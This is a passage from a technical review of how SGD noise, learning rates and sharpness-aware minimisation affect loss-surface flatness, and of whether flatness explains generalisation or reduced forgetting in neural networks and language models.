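Xu and colleagues solve this problem exactly for deep linear networks. If every output has the same independent label noise, SGD chooses the flattest solution. Otherwise, the final curvature depends on how unequal the noise is. In a simple two-layer case with two outputs, their formula gives a sum of eigenvalues 2.3 times the minimum if one output's noise has ten times the standard deviation of the other's, and 18 times the minimum if it has a hundred times. The final curvature doesn't depend on the starting weights, so training on the same task can make one network sharper and another flatter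 if the first starts below the final value and the second starts above it.

In experiments, more unequal label noise also led to sharper solutions in fully connected networks, recurrent networks and transformers. In the linear network, switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening, which is strong evidence that batch noise was the cause.

This result is compatible with the studies that found drift towards flatter places, because those studies make different assumptions about noise. In Yang and colleagues' model and Ignashin and colleagues' formula, the noise variance is proportional to the curvature. For squared error near an exact solution to the noise-free task, this proportionality holds when label noise is equal and independent across outputs, but fails when the noise is unequal. Equal, independent noise is also the case in which Xu and colleagues find that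 SGD favours flatness.

A large learning rate η also limits sharpness, because solutions sharper than 2/η are unstable regardless of the label noise. The analysis by Xu and colleagues assumes stable training, but they suggest that very large learning rates might suppress the preference for sharpness. At small learning rates, the gradient should usually outweigh either kind of drift until training reaches a region of low loss where the gradient is nearly zero.

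Language models may show different effects at different stages of training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) finds that they move from sharper to flatter regions in the first phase, the opposite of progressive sharpening. Xu and colleagues suggest that unequal noise could contribute to sharpening in transformers, since some words are much easier to predict than others. Increasing the batch size partway through a run while keeping the learning rate constant could test this. Sharpening caused by batch noise should then weaken, while sharpening that also occurs under full-batch gradient descent should continue.

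## Tests of whether flatness explains generalisation

Theories of drift predict that large or noisy steps often carry a network towards flatter solutions. Many researchers believe that these solutions also generalise better, meaning that they do better on examples the network did not train on. In many networks, though not all, experiments support the claims that a high learning rate leads to flatter solutions and that it improves test accuracy. The evidence that flatness causes the improvement is much weaker, and most of it concerns sharpness rather than the number of flat directions.

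### Why flat solutions might generalise

The test loss differs from the training loss because it averages over different examples. If the test loss is a copy of the training loss shifted by 0.1 along some direction, then at the training minimum it exceeds the training loss by 0.05 when the curvature along that direction is 10, but by only 0.0005 when the curvature is 0.1. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, object that nothing guarantees such a shift. If the test loss instead has random bumps of its own, a flat minimum can have a larger gap between training and test loss than a sharp one.

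An older argument is that flatter minima generalise better because their weights can be described in fewer bits. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces it to work by Hinton and Zemel and by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. If the loss is allowed to rise by ε, the weights can be off by √(2ε/λ) along a direction with curvature λ. If that curvature is 100 times smaller, the weights can be rounded ten times as coarsely along that direction, which saves about 3.3 bits. A network that needs fewer bits has less room to memorise individual examples, so what it has learned is more likely to hold for new ones.

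By this reasoning, the steepest direction matters no more than any other. Making a thousand directions 100 times flatter saves about 3,300 bits, while making only the steepest one 100 times flatter saves 3.3. The argument therefore supports measures that cover the whole spectrum, such as volume, more than it supports sharpness. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber themselves thought that a minimum should be equally flat for each weight.

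Neither argument explains why training would find flat solutions. The usual extra assumption is that gradient descent tends to end up in minima with large volumes, and that these minima are flat. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) calls this the volume hypothesis. The paper also suggests that flat minima may generalise poorly when there is little training data.

### A bound on sensitivity to the input

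*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) sorts most of the theoretical guarantees into two families. PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to a distribution of weights around the solution, so they give stronger guarantees for solutions that tolerate random changes to their weights. Minima-stability bounds use the fact that training with large steps can settle only at flat minima, and they bound the generalisation error of those minima.

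A simpler bound, which Chen and colleagues take from earlier work by Ma and Ying, connects flatness to how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input:

(1/n) Σ |∇ₓf(xᵢ)|² ≤ (|W|² / min |xᵢ|²) × S

Here ∇ₓf(xᵢ) is the sensitivity of the output to changes in training example xᵢ, |W| is the most that the first layer's weights can stretch an input, min |xᵢ| is the size of the smallest training example, and S is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The bound holds because the first layer multiplies the input by W, so changing the input and changing W affect the rest of the network in the same way. If the output barely changes when W changes, it can't change much when the input changes either.

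The bound assumes squared error, a training loss of zero and a first layer that is linear before its activation function. It limits sensitivity at the training examples. Using it to limit test error also requires assuming that new examples lie close to training examples and that the sensitivity doesn't change much in between.

### The same function with different sharpness

Dinh and colleagues raised the best-known objection to sharpness as an explanation of generalisation. A network that computes f(x) = abx, with one training example x = 1 and a target of 1, has loss ½(ab − 1)². Every setting of a and b with ab = 1 gives the same function.

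| a | b | Sharpness | Actual sensitivity, squared | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 1 | 10,001 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100.01 | 1 | 1.0001 |

These networks make identical predictions on all inputs, so they generalise equally well, although their sharpness differs by a factor of 50. The bound holds in every row, but it is tightest for one of the two sharp settings because it also depends on the first-layer weight a.

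Every row has the same number of exactly flat directions, since each Hessian has one zero eigenvalue. Rescaling in general leaves this number unchanged, because stretching some axes of weight space and shrinking others can't make a curved direction exactly flat.

Counts of near-zero eigenvalues don't have this protection. Suppose one hidden unit with incoming weight a feeds 1,001 outputs, and the targets are 1 for the first output and 0 for the rest. Let b be the weight to the first output. At zero loss, the Hessian has one eigenvalue of a² + b², 1,000 of a², and one of zero. With a = b = 1, only one eigenvalue is below 0.01. With a = 0.05 and b = 20, the network computes the same function, but 1,001 eigenvalues are below 0.01. Setting the threshold relative to the largest eigenvalue makes the problem worse, because that eigenvalue rises from 2 to 400. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral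 density type* (2025) likewise concludes that one could in principle obtain any Hessian eigenvalues without affecting generalisation.

A network's confidence can also change the count without changing its accuracy, because the logarithmic loss flattens as confidence rises. If a two-class network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, doubling the last layer's weights lowers the loss's curvature with respect to the network's score from 0.09 to about 0.012, but the network still picks the same class for every example. Chen and colleagues warn that solutions with large weights can, for the same reason, look deceptively flat under this loss.

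Researchers have responded with measures that rescaling can't change. In the two-weight network, multiplying the curvature along b by b² gives a²b² = 1 in every row. Relative flatness, from Petzka and colleagues, applies this idea to a classifier's last layer. The Fisher–Rao norm multiplies weights by the slopes of the loss along them, so doubling a weight and halving its slope leaves the result unchanged. These measures still need testing against real generalisation, and they don't count flat directions.

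Ordinary training may never reach such lopsided settings, so sharpness might still predict accuracy in practice. Experiments on networks people would actually train are therefore more informative than the constructed examples.

### Lower sharpness without better accuracy

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, varied the training method in several ways and checked whether sharpness and test accuracy changed together. In most experiments, they trained VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and stopped each run at 99% training accuracy. They used the same random starting weights in each setting and no learning rate schedule.

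Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues designed to find flat solutions. Each SAM step moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. A larger ρ penalises sharpness more. Other runs trained a small fully connected network on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) using dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training.

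| Change | Sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batches of 100 | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, batches of 5,000 | Falls | Levels off |
| Learning rate and batch size raised together, small batches | Falls | About the same |
| Larger ρ in SAM, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Larger ρ in SAM, large batches | Falls | No gain, or a slight fall |
| Dropout up to 20% | Falls | Rises slightly |
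| Dropout of 70% instead of 10% | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added | About the same at most learning rates | Rises at high learning rates, falls at low ones |

In some pairs of runs, one with small batches and one with large batches, sharpness was about the same, but the small-batch network did much better on the test images. So there is no particular level of sharpness below which a network generalises well.

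These results show that sharpness is a poor general explanation of test accuracy, but they don't prove that it has no effect, because every change in the table alters more than sharpness. Heavy dropout, for example, might hurt accuracy by limiting what the network can learn, even if the extra flatness helps a little. The batch normalisation result is harder to reconcile with sharpness as the explanation, because accuracy changed while sharpness stayed about the same.

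The pattern also varies between networks. In networks with batch normalisation, higher learning rates and SAM improved accuracy even with large batches, although the SAM result comes from one run per setting. The benefit of a high learning rate also depended on the network in the catapult experiments. Kaur and colleagues measured only the largest eigenvalue and caution that other measures of flatness might behave differently.

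### Training instabilities and rotating eigenvectors

Wang and Roberts (2025) argue in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent* that high learning rates help because they make training temporarily unstable. Their proposed mechanism involves both the direction of the steepest eigenvector and its eigenvalue.

The loss ½(pq)², with weights p = −0.1 and q = 10, illustrates the mechanism. The eigenvector of greatest curvature lies about 1.1 degrees from the p axis. The curvature along it is about 100, so the stability limit for the learning rate is about 0.02. One step at a learning rate of 0.015 moves p to 0.05 and halves the angle to about 0.6 degrees. One step at 0.025 instead moves p to 0.15 and increases the angle to about 1.7 degrees. The eigenvector therefore turns towards the p axis when the learning rate is below the stability limit and away from it when the rate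 is above.

Wang and Roberts saw similar eigenvector rotations in a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST. In one cycle, sharpness reached the stability limit at epoch 131 and dropped suddenly around epoch 149, and training was stable again by epoch 154. When they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value during such an instability, the eigenvectors rotated back. They conjecture that the rotations help the network reach a flatter region.

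They also prove that instability leads to flattening, but only in a simplified model. In this model, the logarithm of a curvature measure moves up or down with equal probability, and the moves are larger when curvature is high. Suppose the logarithm starts at 0 and each move has size 1 + 0.1 times its current value. Moving up then down ends at 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, and moving down then up ends at −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. Moving down twice ends at −1.9, and moving up twice ends at 2.1. The average is still 0, but three of the four paths end below the start. The proof depends on treating the changes as coin flips, although full-batch gradient descent is deterministic once the starting weights are set. The measure describes how far the surface departs from a quadratic along its steepest directions, so the result doesn't predict more near-zero eigenvalues.

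To test the effect on accuracy, they trained small VGG networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, without batch noise, until training accuracy exceeded 99.99%. Test accuracy was level for learning rates below the stability limit and rose sharply above it, until very high rates made it worse again. The benefit also appeared with more data:

| Network and training images | η = 0.1 | η = 0.8 | η = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
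| VGG19, 50,000 images | 67.1% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| VGG19, 500,000 images including altered copies | 78.1% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
| ResNet20, 500,000 images including altered copies | 83.7% | 86.5% | 87.3% |

In another experiment, networks were trained at a high learning rate until training accuracy reached 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, then at a low rate of 0.021. The later the switch, the lower the final sharpness and the higher the test accuracy. All the networks finished at the same low rate, so a difference in the final learning rate can't explain the result.

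This is good evidence that high learning rates improve accuracy in these networks and leave them flatter. But the learning rate affects much besides flatness, and no run changed it while keeping flatness fixed. One comparison even counts against sharpness as the cause, because SGD with a high initial learning rate consistently did better on test images than full-batch gradient descent, although both reached similar sharpness after the switch to a low learning rate. In an earlier version of the study, *Can Stability Be Detrimental?* (2024), Wang and Roberts noted that the amount of rotation sometimes predicted generalisation better than sharpness did.

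Normalisation may explain much of the difference between these accuracy gains and the results of Kaur and colleagues, who found no lasting benefit from high learning rates with large batches. The VGG networks of Wang and Roberts used a form of batch normalisation, and Kaur and colleagues also saw a benefit once they added batch normalisation.

### Seeking flatness early or late

SAM targets flatness more directly than a high learning rate does, and researchers can switch it on for only part of a run. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of partial use on WideResNet, ResNet and VGG networks with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024). For each comparison, they kept the starting weights, batch order and total number of epochs the same.

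In a WideResNet, switching from SGD to SAM for the last one to five epochs gave nearly the same test error and sharpness as using SAM throughout. Networks that used SAM for the first 80% of training and SGD for the rest lost most of the benefit in both accuracy and sharpness.

After a late switch to SAM, the network stayed in the same valley, in the sense that the loss had no barrier along the straight line between the SGD and SAM solutions. Zhou and colleagues explain the switch with a stability limit. Let F be the sum of the squared Hessian eigenvalues at a zero-loss solution. For squared error, and under an assumption about how batch noise lines up with curvature, SGD can only stay at the solution if F is below some limit C. For SAM, the condition is stricter:

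F(1 + kF) ≤ C

where k grows with the square of ρ. If C = 10,000 and k = 0.0002, for example, SAM lowers the largest stable F from 10,000 to 5,000. A solution that was stable under SGD can therefore become unstable as soon as SAM begins. This limit has little to do with nearly flat directions, because a thousand eigenvalues of 0.01 add only 0.1 to F.

If a few final epochs largely set both sharpness and test error, flatness gained in the middle of training may not last. In Wang and Roberts's experiments, however, an early period at a high learning rate had lasting benefits. The two methods differ later in training, where Zhou and colleagues returned to ordinary SGD while Wang and Roberts finished at a low, stable learning rate. Neither study tracked the near-zero part of the spectrum.

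### Sharper networks that generalise better

Even SAM's success may not come from flatness. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers with and without weight decay, altered copies of the images, and SAM. Each method started from the same ten sets of weights and used the same data order. They measured flatness using relative flatness, the Fisher–Rao norm and a measure based on random changes to the weights.

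Networks trained with these methods were often sharper than networks trained without them, yet did better on test images. They also tended to give more reliable confidence estimates and to handle corrupted images better. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) had already found larger top eigenvalues in regularised networks that generalised better, but that result was open to the rescaling objection. Relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm are much less exposed to it.

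The relationship also depended on which networks the team compared. Among 240 ResNet-18 and VGG19 networks, flatness correlated with a smaller gap between training and test performance in those trained without altered images or SAM, but not in those trained with both. A correlation across a mixed collection of networks can therefore differ from the correlation within each group.

In a simpler experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of points, one inside the other, using 100 random starts per setting. Moving the rings closer together made the trained networks sharper, although every one still classified all the test points correctly. Training on randomly assigned labels increased sharpness far more, and these networks did generalise poorly. Sharpness seems to reflect how tightly the network has to draw its boundary between classes, and a tight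 boundary can result from memorising noise or from the demands of the task.

There is also some evidence that flatness helps cause generalisation. In a 2025 study of grokking (delayed generalisation), described by Mason-Williams and colleagues, Ting Han and colleagues prevented networks from becoming flatter, as measured by relative flatness. The networks then had trouble leaving the memorisation phase. This tests the role of flatness more directly than changing the learning rate does. But a constraint that keeps a network sharp also restricts which functions it can easily learn, and that restriction might be what delays generalisation.

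### Flatness and forgetting in language models

For language models, the best evidence links flatness to less catastrophic forgetting rather than to better generalisation. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens, using either AdamW or SAM. SAM did not improve the loss on held-out text, and sometimes made it slightly worse.

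The advantage appeared after the team fine-tuned the 60-million-weight models on computer code. Among models that had learned the code equally well, the loss on the original kind of text rose by 0.5 with AdamW but by only 0.1 with SAM. It still rose less with SAM when the team compared models that had the same loss before fine-tuning, so the advantage didn't come merely from SAM slowing down training.

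Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the original model worse. Using SAM only during the last 10% of training, while the learning rate decayed, gave much of the benefit. The team then applied SAM to OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion weights, during a late training stage of 50 billion tokens.

| OLMo-2-1B, after the late stage | Result with SAM |
|---|---|
| Average benchmark score before any changes | 42.9, against 43.2 without SAM |
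| Forgetting after training on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% less |
| Forgetting after training on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% less |
| Forgetting after training on Tülu-3 (following instructions) | 35% less |
| Damage from rounding the weights to 4 bits | 40% less |

The paper gives conflicting accounts of a fourth dataset, MusicPile. Its results section reports less forgetting there, while its conclusion reports no improvement.

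The link to flatness is fairly direct here. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d along a line with curvature κ, the loss on the original text rises by about ½κd². Moving a distance of 2 raises the loss by 0.5 if κ = 0.25, and by 0.1 if κ = 0.05. Watts and colleagues measured lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction in models trained with SAM or higher learning rates. The formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially after long training, so curvature is a better guide to which models forget less than to how much they forget.

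These results support the idea that flat solutions tolerate changes to their weights, but this is close to the definition of flatness. They are not evidence that flatness improves predictions on new text. Any such effect may be small, since language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. Curvature along one fine-tuning direction also doesn't show how many directions are flat.

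### Sensitivity to inputs as the missing link

If flatness sometimes occurs with good generalisation and sometimes doesn't, both may depend on something else. MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey (2023), in *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation*, propose that the link is the network's sensitivity to its inputs, which also appears in Ma and Ying's bound.

MacDonald and colleagues' account begins with progressive sharpening. To fit the training data, a network has to give different outputs to examples with different labels, even when the examples are close together. If two examples are a distance D apart, their targets differ by T, and each output is within ℓ of its target, the outputs differ by at least T − 2ℓ. Somewhere between the examples, the sensitivity of the output to the input must be at least (T − 2ℓ)/D. With D = 10 and T = 1.4, this minimum rises from 0.04 when ℓ =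 0.5 to 0.12 when ℓ = 0.1. They prove a version of this bound for the most sensitive training example, with a correction for how much the sensitivity varies nearby.

Higher sensitivity should in turn raise sharpness, because the sensitivities of the later layers help determine the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. MacDonald and colleagues treat this step as an assumption that holds under certain conditions and do not prove it in general. They tested the account by moving the target values further apart, which made sharpening more severe, as the account predicts.

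They then derive a bound on the gap between training and test performance that shrinks as sensitivity at the training examples falls. On this view, flatness helps only when it comes with low sensitivity. The two don't always occur together, because sharpness also depends on the curvature of the loss function and on how strongly each layer responds to its weights, and because the first layer's sensitivity to its input drops out of the formula. With the logarithmic loss, for example, a very confident network can be flat but sensitive. In experiments with several regularisation methods, sensitivity always correlated better with generalisation than sharpness did.

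This accounts for more of the mixed evidence than flatness alone, including regularised networks that are sharper but generalise better. It also means that learning requires some sharpening, since a network with no sensitivity gives the same output for every input and can't tell a cat from a dog. Chen and colleagues found that their measures of sensitivity correlated with sharpness across 181 pretrained vision transformers. They computed sharpness with squared error because the original loss was too close to zero to distinguish the models.

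### Degeneracy instead of basin width

Singular learning theory offers another alternative to sharpness, the local learning coefficient (LLC). Watanabe showed that, under certain conditions, Bayesian learning from n examples gives an expected test loss about LLC/n above the lowest possible loss. A quadratic bowl in 1,000 dimensions has an LLC of 500, however wide or narrow it is, so with 100,000 examples the excess loss is about 0.005. If 500 of the directions are exactly flat instead, the LLC is 250 and the excess is about 0.0025. If those 500 directions are only 100 times less curved, the predicted excess stays at 0.005.

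The description-length argument leads to the same conclusion when there is enough data. Making a direction 100 times flatter saves 3.3 bits regardless of the number of examples, n. Making it exactly flat saves about ½ log₂ n bits, which is 10 bits for a million examples and grows with n.

This theory gives flat directions a more definite role than any account based on sharpness, and rescaling does not affect its predictions. But the formula applies to Bayesian learning with very large n, not to SGD. With a limited number of examples, a direction much flatter than about 1/n can behave almost as if it were exactly flat, so the distinction between degeneracy and width becomes less clear. A lower LLC should help only when two solutions fit the data about equally well, and in the small transformers, the LLC rose during the main period of learning as the predictions improved.

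### Flat directions gained in the middle stage

Neither these intervention studies nor *Comparing Dynamics* counted how many flat directions a network gains in the middle stage of training and compared the increase with test accuracy.

To test whether flatness explains generalisation, a researcher could copy a network several times at the start of the loss's main descent and train the copies in ways that produce different numbers of flat directions. At the end of this stage, the copies would need the same training loss, learning rate and typical confidence, so that none of these could explain a difference in accuracy. Scaling each layer's weights to a standard size before counting flat directions would remove the simplest effects of rescaling. The researcher would then finish training all the copies in the same way and measure the flat directions and test accuracy again, since the SAM experiments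 suggest that a few late epochs can undo an earlier difference.
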